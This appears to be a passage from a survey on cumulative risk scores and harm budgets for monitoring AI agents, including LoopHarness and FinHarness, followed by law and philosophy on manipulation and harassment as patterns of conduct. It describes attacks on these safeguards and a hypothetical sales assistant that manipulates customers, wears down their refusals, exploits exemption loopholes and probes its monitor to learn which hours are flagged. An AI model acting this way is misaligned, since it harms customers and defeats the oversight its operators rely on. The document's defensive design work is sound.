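*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-way label with finitely many levels can change only finitely often and must then settle. In SafetyDrift, the maximum data level can rise at most four times and the maximum tool level at most three, so both stop changing after at most seven rises in total. The proof does not establish whether they settle at the worst level or at a harmless one.

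The conclusion also requires that, from every level the agent can reach, some route to a violation has a nonzero chance. This is enough in a chain with finitely many levels and fixed chances, but not if the chances change over time. Suppose the chance of a violation is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. It is never zero, yet the chance of avoiding a violation forever is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals one half.

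The table can't establish the premise for every agent because it pools different kinds of task. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the agents at "critical" have a 14% chance of a violation at each step and the other half have none. The average is 7%, and a chain that uses it predicts a violation within 50 steps in nearly every run, though about half the runs would never contain one. In the real data, violation rates also differed sharply between kinds of task, and 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

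Dhodapkar and Pishori warn that the result applies only to agents that operate indefinitely without supervision, and that real agents finish their tasks and stop. They recommend using the chance of a violation within the expected length of the task, which doesn't depend on the claim about agents that run forever. An operator can also make the extra premise false by withholding network access from an agent that will handle sensitive files.

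### Scores that stop decaying

Wu and colleagues, whose work on checks that reset between runs came up earlier, also built a safeguard called LoopHarness. It supervises agents that work in rounds, each time finding a task, doing it, checking the result and saving notes for the next round. Among other records, LoopHarness keeps a risk score R for the whole series. If r(i) is the strongest evidence of an attack in round i, then

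R(i) = max(r(i), γ × R(i − 1)).

In Wu and colleagues' main test of the score, γ is 0.7, so old evidence fades by 30% a round. But once the agent or its input has broken certain rules, such as forging where a task came from or tampering with saved notes, γ becomes 1 permanently and the score can never fall again. They say the score *latches*.

r(i) is deliberately narrow. Neither a risky but authorized action, such as deleting a database on request, nor a reviewer's uncertainty raises it. If they did, ordinary but important work would gradually restrict the agent, as the faulty charges did above.

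The score is the highest evidence value from any round so far, not the sum, so 300 rounds with evidence of 0.01 each leave it at 0.01. Evidence of an attack therefore still counts in later rounds, but small harms don't accumulate.

Wu and colleagues prove that with decay alone, the score restricts the agent for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the system blocks certain actions while R is at least θ, and evidence of strength ρ arrives once. The block ends after

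k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

rounds, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 and then to 0.39, so k = 2. The length of the series doesn't appear in the formula, so the block lasts two rounds whether the agent works for ten rounds or ten thousand. With the latch, R stays at 0.8 and the block never ends by itself.

They tested this prediction with 200 attacks per setting. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for each number of quiet rounds after the evidence.

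| Quiet rounds | Score resets each round | Score decays | Score latches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The agents completed between 95.5% and 97.5% of the matching harmless tasks in every setting.

LoopHarness also comes with a limit on *unauthorized irreversible actions*, such as payments that the operator would not have approved. Some of these break a written rule, so ordinary software can count them without asking a model. Others obey every written rule and are still not what the operator wanted. Let B be the number of counted actions at which the system halts, m the most irreversible actions possible in one round, and δ the smallest chance that the checker notices a round containing an action of the second sort. Then the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is at most

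(B + m − 1) + m/δ.

The first part of the bound covers the actions that break a written rule. At the last check before the system halts, the count is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow before the next check. The second part covers the rest. Each round that contains one of these has at least a probability δ of being the last, so there are on average at most 1/δ such rounds, each with at most m actions. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 4 + 4 = 8 actions, however many rounds the system runs. With δ = 0.05, it is 44.

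The proof makes three assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and no round can contain more than m.
- The checker's chance of noticing never drops below δ, whatever has happened before.
- The count never goes down, even after a restart or when the system restores its saved notes.

Wu and colleagues state explicitly that the first part of the bound is a budget with a count that never falls. The bound doesn't use the latched score. The latch determines how long restricted actions stay unavailable, while the count limits how many unauthorized ones can happen.

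The assumption about δ is the weakest of the three. When Wu and colleagues attacked the system in 18 ways, its lowest block rate was 51%, or 39% when the checker was the same model as the agent. They caution that these rates don't measure δ, which has to hold for every possible history. The assumption would probably fail for the sales assistant. If the shop would not have approved message 212, the message is unauthorized even though it broke no written rule, and a checker has little chance of catching it.

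In the largest test of LoopHarness, with 1,000 attack episodes of ten rounds each, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of episodes with LoopHarness and in 88.4% to 97.6% with the alternatives. The agents completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks. But each type of attack broke a rule that one part of LoopHarness was built to enforce, so the alternatives, most of which kept no such records, were unlikely to stop them. The result shows that the parts work as designed, but not how well the system would handle attacks its designers hadn't thought of.

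The latch has a serious drawback, which is that LoopHarness has no way to clear it. When Wu and colleagues ran episodes in which the only attack was to trigger the latch, no episode finished all its tasks. Without the outer safeguards, every episode did. They conclude that someone with verified authority should be able to clear the score for a specific purpose, but that it shouldn't clear just because time has passed.

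*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a safeguard for finance agents that shares several authors with LoopHarness, uses nearly the same formula. It scores each message from the user and lets the score decay by 30% per turn. The decay stops for the rest of the session if the user has referred to something that doesn't exist, pretended that the system is in test mode, or cited an approval code that nobody issued. Signs of pressure and urgency can score just as high, but they still decay. A weak signal of 0.30 falls to 0.21 after one quiet turn, which is too low to trigger a warning.

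FinHarness has a second, shorter record that adds up the risk scores of the last five steps and sends the next decision to a stronger model if the total exceeds 1. In one example, five steps each score 0.22, too low for any check on single steps to flag, but their total of 1.10 sends the next decision to the stronger model. Steps that each score 0.20 or less never trigger this, however many there are.

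On a test with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests, FinHarness reduced successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. This is weak evidence for its way of keeping records. When the stronger model was used for every step without FinHarness's scores, 17.8% of attacks succeeded and 36.4% of legitimate requests were approved, which is not significantly different from FinHarness's results. The cases also averaged only 3.2 judged steps, so a five-step window rarely had to drop anything.

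### Should harm ever be written off?

Letting entries expire is easiest to justify when the harm is annoyance. A customer who got 30 sales emails in March has probably stopped minding by December. If the limit kept the shop from ever emailing that customer again, it would no longer protect anybody.

A leak is different because somebody may have copied the file and may use it at any time. Dhodapkar and Pishori justify making a violation permanent by saying, "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email."

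Even for annoyance, there is a case for a tally that never goes down, because the time the customer lost to those emails in March is still lost in December. A running sum measures how much the customer has put up with, so a shop should use it to limit how much of a person's attention it takes. If the shop instead wants to avoid bothering people who are already irritated, it should use a decaying sum, which more closely tracks how irritated they are now. A limit of 1 unit in any 30 days is a compromise, since it counts every message in full for 30 days and then not at all.

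Time is also a poor guide to when a harm ends. A leaked password becomes harmless when its owner changes it, which might be a minute or three years after the leak. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that an event, rather than the passage of time, should clear the record.

Some losses can reverse. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) measures privacy loss from the answers a person actually gave, so the total can go down. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely otherwise. One "yes" supports a true "yes" three times as strongly as a true "no", which is a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the person answers again and says "no", the two answers cancel and the loss returns to zero. A tally that added the worst-case loss for each answer would be at 2.2.

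In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) show that this kind of overstatement can grow without limit. In one of their examples, an odometer that knows how each answer was produced but not what it was must overstate the loss by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of answers, while one that sees the answers overstates it by a bounded amount. They also warn that some natural ways of using the answers to decide when to stop don't protect privacy, so the more accurate tally isn't automatically safe to use as a budget.

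Apologies and corrections are harder to judge. Suppose the sales assistant wrongly tells a customer that an offer ends tonight, and the customer buys. A correction can prevent further purchases, a refund returns the money, and an apology may restore some trust. The assistant still misled the customer, but these repairs leave the customer better off. A tally that ignores them gives the operator no reason to build an agent that makes them.

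If repairs could lower an agent's tally of harm, the agent could use them to make room for more harm. An agent that could cancel 30 pushy messages with one apology could then send 30 more, and the apology would itself be another message. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. An operator could avoid this by recording harms and repairs separately and having a person decide when a repair justifies an exception.

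In rough outline, the information-flow system of Kravchenko and colleagues uses labels that only become more restrictive. The researchers prove that reading more data can never unblock an action that a label has blocked. Someone with authority can still approve the action, but the approval covers only that exact action, once. The log records the approval, and the label doesn't change. The agent can also avoid the restriction in advance. To read an untrusted web page, it starts a temporary copy of itself, which returns only a few values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity. The main agent's label stays the same, provided that the operator's policy trusts those values. Anything the copy did in the outside world stays in the shared log.

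In tests on 20 office tasks, an agent with these options completed 88% of its attempts, and no attack succeeded. Completion fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies, again with no successful attacks. Most of the useful work therefore depended on a legitimate way around the permanent record. These exceptions concern access to data, though, and don't settle when someone who has harmed a person has made up for it.

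Offsetting one person's harm with other people's benefits raises a different objection. Suppose that each month the assistant's messages benefit 100 customers by 0.05 units each and harm another by 3 units. A tally that subtracted benefits from harms would show a net gain of 2 units. Someone who cares only about total welfare may accept that result, and it is reasonable in some settings, as when a hospital's reminders irritate a few patients and prevent many missed appointments. But the harmed customer, who received 300 messages, gets none of the benefit and never agreed to the exchange. A limit for each person caps the harm any one of them can suffer, however much the others gain.

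### Separate accounts

Keeping a separate tally for each kind of harm would answer several of these objections. The annoyance tally could fall each day. Lost money could come off its tally when the customer gets a refund, and a leak could stay on its tally until somebody showed that the data were no longer dangerous. Each customer would have their own tallies, so a benefit to one could not cancel a harm to another.

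However, separate accounts can bring back the original problem. Suppose there are ten accounts, each with a limit of 1 unit, and a customer's total in each is 0.9. No account has reached its limit, but the customer has suffered 9 units of harm. Preventing this also requires an overall tally, which means putting annoyance, lost money and lost privacy on one scale, the comparison that separate accounts were supposed to avoid.

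More accounts also mean more false alarms. If each of ten accounts has an independent 5% chance of stopping a harmless run, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Some harms don't show up in any single tally. A message that mentions a customer's debts may add little to the annoyance tally and nothing to the leak tally, since the shop already had the information and told nobody else. But combined with a dozen polite reminders about an expensive loan, it may put the customer under heavy pressure. SafetyDrift's twelve rules, which combine what the agent has seen with what it has done, are one way to catch such combinations, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

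## Manipulation and harassment as patterns of conduct

A message about a customer's debts and a dozen reminders about a loan may together put her under heavy pressure, even if every message is true and courteous. Most of the leading philosophical accounts of manipulation imply, for different reasons, that such messages can add up to manipulation, though an operator could argue that they can't. Similarly, some of the rules that legislators and judges have made about harassment apply to a whole course of conduct rather than to any single act.

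### Can honest messages manipulate?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition, 300 openly commercial messages are not manipulation, however annoying, because the customer knows what the shop wants.

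The timing of the messages could still be manipulative. Suppose the assistant has learned that a customer tends to buy things late at night after a bad day, and it writes to her then. She reads every message but doesn't know why it came at that hour. One message at 11 p.m. is weak evidence of manipulation. A check of the whole month would show that nearly all of them came late, but finding out why would require the assistant's scheduling rule.

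Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle described it in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. True messages can have both effects. Suppose the customer has looked at 100 products, and six of them run low during the month. The assistant tells her about all six and never mentions the other 94. If she judges the shop's stock by these messages, she will think the things she likes usually sell out, and she may buy in a hurry.

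No single message gives her this false belief, and removing any one of them would hardly change it. Even a check of the complete message log could miss the problem, because the log doesn't include the 94 products that the assistant left out.

The pressure account explains why nagging is manipulative, which the other two accounts don't, since nagging is neither hidden nor a trick. On this account, people manipulate others by attaching unwelcome consequences to refusal, without going as far as coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he didn't. For the shop's customer, the consequence of refusing is another message. That burden is tiny after one message and considerable after forty.

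Repeated requests can also succeed without persuading anyone. Suppose a customer who doesn't want a product has a 3% chance of giving in each time the assistant asks, because she is tired or distracted. If the occasions are independent, her chance of giving in at least once in 40 requests is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. Her opinion of the product needn't have changed, and the shop's records will show a sale that followed a friendly message. Michael Cholbi has suggested that resisting temptation wears people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If so, her chance of giving in would rise during the campaign, and 70% would be too low.

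Persistence isn't always manipulative, though. The Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is too much influence, but it doesn't seem manipulative. An operator who checks only for manipulation would therefore miss a campaign that harasses without manipulating.

### Where the fault lies

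In some of these examples, an individual step is itself harmful. Once the customer has written "please stop", the assistant's next sales message is disrespectful, however politely worded. A checker needs her earlier reply to see this, but the fault is in sending that message. The same is true of the fortieth request after 39 refusals.

The messages about low stock are different. Each is true and relevant, and the customer might be glad to have any one of them. The fault is in which messages the agent chose to send, so a checker that remembered every earlier message would still find nothing wrong with the sixth.

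Michael Klenk's account of manipulation depends even less on the messages themselves. In his view, a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. An assistant that sends whichever message has led to the most purchases fits this description, even in a month when all of those messages are informative. A second assistant that chose messages because they were informative might send exactly the same ones. On Klenk's account, only the first would be manipulating the customer, and no one could tell the two apart by checking the log.

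Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. He treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, and an influence can have more or fewer of these, to different degrees. On his view, no clear boundary separates manipulative from innocent influence. "Manipulative" is vague like "pestering", but along several dimensions, so an operator can't replace it with a single count.

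### Two acts or more

In England and Wales, the UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, which includes causing alarm or distress, rather than listing forbidden messages or gestures. The Act originally required "conduct on at least two occasions", and it still does where there is one victim. Since July 2005, it has also covered people who harass two or more others to persuade somebody to do something they have no obligation to do, or not to do something they are entitled to do. In such a case, one occasion for each victim is enough.

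Two acts are only the minimum, so a second email doesn't necessarily turn the first into harassment. The definition sets neither a maximum number of acts nor a period within which they must fall. The Act leaves the rest to judgment. Someone ought to know that a course of conduct is harassment if "a reasonable person in possession of the same information" would think so. Like a trajectory-level check, this test covers the whole course of conduct. A shop with a complete mailing log would probably struggle to excuse itself on the grounds that its checker read only one message at a time.

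A separate offense in the same Act, *Putting people in fear of violence*, requires the victim to fear "on at least two occasions" that somebody will use violence against them. Each of the two occasions must cause that fear, whereas ordinary harassment may consist of acts that would have been tolerable separately. Companies can commit these offenses too. Card and Molloy (2016), in *Protection from harassment or stalking*, cite a 2011 case against the Bank of Scotland for the rule that the defendant in a criminal case can be a corporation.

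One part of the US federal stalking law, section 2261A in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers people who use the mail or electronic communications for a "course of conduct" that causes, or would reasonably be expected to cause, "substantial emotional distress". According to FindLaw, a course of conduct is a pattern "composed of 2 or more acts, evidencing a continuity of purpose". All 300 of the sales assistant's messages are connected by the same purpose, which is to win the customer back. But the law also requires an intent to kill, injure, harass, intimidate or place someone under surveillance, which an ordinary sales campaign wouldn't have.

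### A wrong without a date

Abner Morgan, a Black electrical worker at Amtrak, the US passenger railroad, said he had suffered racial discrimination during nearly all of his five years there. Some of the incidents had happened too long before his complaint for him to sue over them separately. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Abner Morgan, Jr* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished discrete acts, such as a firing, which happen on a definite day, from a hostile work environment, which "cannot be said to occur on any particular day". A hostile environment develops over days or perhaps years, and "a single act of harassment may not be actionable on its own". The Court reasoned that such claims rest on "the cumulative effect of individual acts".

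The Court recognized a kind of wrong that has no particular step a monitor could refuse. A court, like an auditor, judges the record afterwards and never has to say which remark made the workplace hostile. The legal test therefore can't supply the cutoff that the shop's monitor needs.

The Court also ruled that an employee can rely on older incidents of harassment as long as one act of the harassment falls within the filing period, as Friedman explains in *Continuing Violations After Morgan*. This extension doesn't apply to discrete acts. We can use the same rule to keep a tally. Suppose a shop sent a customer 25 sales messages in January, none from February to May, and one in June. In June, a rolling 30-day window would count one message, while a tally modeled on *Morgan* would count 26, provided that the June message continued the same campaign. Old messages wouldn't lose weight over time,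 as they do in a decaying sum, but they would have no effect until the shop wrote again.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act is a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission, in its guidelines on the prohibited practices, divides the rule into four conditions, all of which must hold:

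1. Somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses one of the listed techniques.
3. The technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behavior, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

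There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behavior and from the behavior to the harm. This link connects separate acts, as a shared purpose does in the stalking law. The article doesn't specify a number of acts or a period, so even a thousand messages might not break the rule, though a single one could.

Under Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The Commission's guidelines add that psychological harms may accumulate without being immediately apparent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities deciding under the guidelines whether a harm is significant consider factors including its "context and cumulative effects", duration and reversibility.

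Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden to fall under the Act. Recital 29 also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, which could include nagging. The guidelines point out that the EU's Court of Justice has found that accurate information can mislead, depending on how it is presented, so the messages about low stock could count as well. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from feedback during training, although a provider isn't responsible for incidental manipulation if it has taken appropriate precautions.

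Even so, the sales assistant's conduct over the month would probably fall outside the ban. Annoyance and an unwanted purchase or two are unlikely to be significant harm, and the guidelines recommend interpreting the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high. Recital 29 also exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the assistant had worn down a customer with little money until she took out an expensive loan.

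The ban has applied since February 2, 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2 of that year, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which came into force on July 27, 2026, added prohibitions to Article 5 on sexual images of people who haven't consented and on child sexual abuse material, but did not change the rule on manipulation.

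| Legal test | Number of acts | Period | What connects the acts | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK harassment | At least two for one victim | None set | They form one course of conduct | No, if the person ought to have known |
| US federal stalking | At least two | None set | Continuity of purpose | Yes |
| Hostile work environment after *Morgan* | None set, but one may not be enough | One act must fall within the filing period | They contribute to the same environment | The claim rests on the cumulative effect |
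| EU ban on manipulative AI | None set | None set; harm may accumulate | Each link in the chain from technique to harm | No |

None of these laws specifies how many acts are too many. Any number they give is the minimum that can form a pattern, and people judge the rest from the whole record. An operator could divide the task the same way. Starting with the second message to the same customer, the check would judge the new message together with the campaign so far, and a cap would stop the campaign well before most people would call it harassment.

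### Rating messages and rating campaigns

A survey could measure whether people object to the individual messages or only to the campaign. Experimenters would show one group each message alone, a second group each message with the customer's earlier replies, and a third group the whole campaign. A fourth group would also learn what the assistant had left out. If objections begin in the second group, the fault is in sending particular messages after particular replies, and a check on single steps could catch it if the check included those replies. If they begin only in the fourth group, even the complete log isn't enough to reveal the fault.

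Ratings wouldn't reveal hidden influence, because the raters might be no more aware of it than the customer. The shop would have to assign customers to different schedules at random and compare what they did. Suppose customers who get the messages late at night buy twice as much as those who get the same messages at noon, and also return a much larger share of what they buy. The texts are identical, so the difference must come from the timing. The returns suggest that the late-night customers made decisions they no longer agreed with the next day.

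Replacing the human raters with a language model would be unwise because the judges tested on ATBench rarely recognized psychological and emotional harm.

### Charging a message for its part in a pattern

A checker can apply a budget to a pattern of messages by subtracting the amount each message adds to the estimated harm of the whole campaign. The budget guarantee doesn't depend on dividing the harm fairly, so nobody has to decide how much of it belongs to message 31. Message 31 may use more of the budget than message 3 even if it is no worse, because the amount subtracted measures the increase in the campaign's estimated harm, not how bad the message is on its own.

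This works well against attempts to wear down a customer's refusals. Suppose that the first message uses 0.01 of a budget of 1, and the amount doubles each time the customer refuses. If she refuses every time, the first six messages use 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.63. The seventh would use 0.64 and bring the total to 1.27, so the gate blocks it. If she never refuses, the assistant can send 100 messages. The doubling is arbitrary, but any steep increase limits how often the assistant can ignore a refusal. Where the refusal is clear, a simpler rule is better. "No sales messages after the customer has asked us to stop" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it without a budget.

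Selective truth is harder to count against a budget. The checker would have to know about the 94 products in good supply, compare them with the six the assistant mentioned, and estimate how far the customer's impression was from the truth. The harm can also fall when the assistant adds the missing information, but the total counted against a budget never does. It would make more sense to regulate the selection itself, for instance by requiring the assistant to give the overall stock figures whenever it mentions a shortage.

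A budget for harm also misses manipulation that does no harm. Suppose the assistant uses the customer's low mood to sell her a pair of running shoes, and she takes up running and is happier for it. There may be no harm to count, yet many philosophers would say that the assistant wronged her. Some think it interfered with her autonomy, and others that it treated her as a device to operate rather than a person to reason with. Sarah Buss rejects the first explanation, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that much everyday manipulation is benign. An operator who accepts either explanation needs rules about methods as well as a limit on harm, such as a ban on using a customer's mood to time a sales pitch.

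### Legitimate reminders

A message count treats wanted and unwanted messages alike. Suppose a customer has a weekly coffee subscription and asks for a reminder two days before each payment. She will get four or five reminders a month, or eight to ten messages if the shop also sends a notice for each delivery. These would use up to a third of a monthly cap of 30. Under a cap of 8, the shop would in some months have to stop sending messages that protect her from unwanted payments.

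The laws avoid this problem by looking at the reason for the conduct. The *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* makes exceptions for conduct that the law requires, that prevents or detects crime, or that was reasonable in the circumstances. An operator could similarly exempt messages that the customer requested or that the law requires. An assistant under pressure to sell could exploit this by attaching a sales pitch to every delivery notice, but counting any message that contains a pitch as a sales message would close the loophole. The exemption should also end when the customer withdraws her request, after which the payment reminders would count like any other message.

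Mistakes in either direction matter. If the shop's classifier wrongly treats one sales message in ten as a reminder, a cap of 30 allows about 33 sales messages, which is tolerable. But an assistant that tries different wordings may find ones the classifier gets wrong and use only those, which would make the cap useless. The shop is therefore safer if it decides which templates are reminders and counts everything the assistant writes freely toward the cap.

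### What a tally for one customer should record

Counting messages is enough to enforce a cap, but not to judge whether a pattern of messages is harassment or manipulation. To support that judgment, the tally must also include the facts a reasonable person would want before deciding.

| Entry in the record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Every message to the customer from any of the shop's agents, by email, text or phone | Several agents that each stay under their own cap |
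| Whether she asked for the message, and whether she has since changed her mind | Reminders that have become unwanted |
| Her replies, including "not now" and silence | Wearing down of refusals |
| The time of each message and the rule that chose it | Hidden timing |
| What the message claimed, and the relevant facts that the assistant left out | Selective truth |
| What she bought, returned or complained about afterwards | Decisions that she didn't stand by |

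Silence is the hardest entry to interpret. A customer who doesn't answer may not mind the messages, may not have read them, or may have given up asking the shop to stop. Treating silence as agreement would give the assistant a reason to prefer customers who don't complain. It seems more sensible to raise the penalty for each message slowly during a long silence and reset it only if the customer does something positive, such as placing an order and keeping it.

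The record should also cover the whole campaign, even if the annoyance from old messages fades. Not pestering someone is like one of Tenenbaum and Raffman's vague projects, which succeed or fail over a whole period, so a judge who sees only the last week can't tell whether the requirement has been met. A tally modeled on *Morgan* would keep the old entries but count them only if the shop wrote again.

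A record this detailed is dangerous in itself. It shows when the customer is tired, which arguments nearly worked and how many times she usually refuses before giving in. An assistant with access to it could manipulate her far more effectively, and the Commission's guidelines give messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique. The shop should therefore keep the record in the monitor and tell the assistant only whether it may send the message. Even then, an assistant that proposes the same message at every hour of the day can learn which hours the monitor treats as suspicious. The monitor could count refused proposals against the assistant too, or limit how many it may make.
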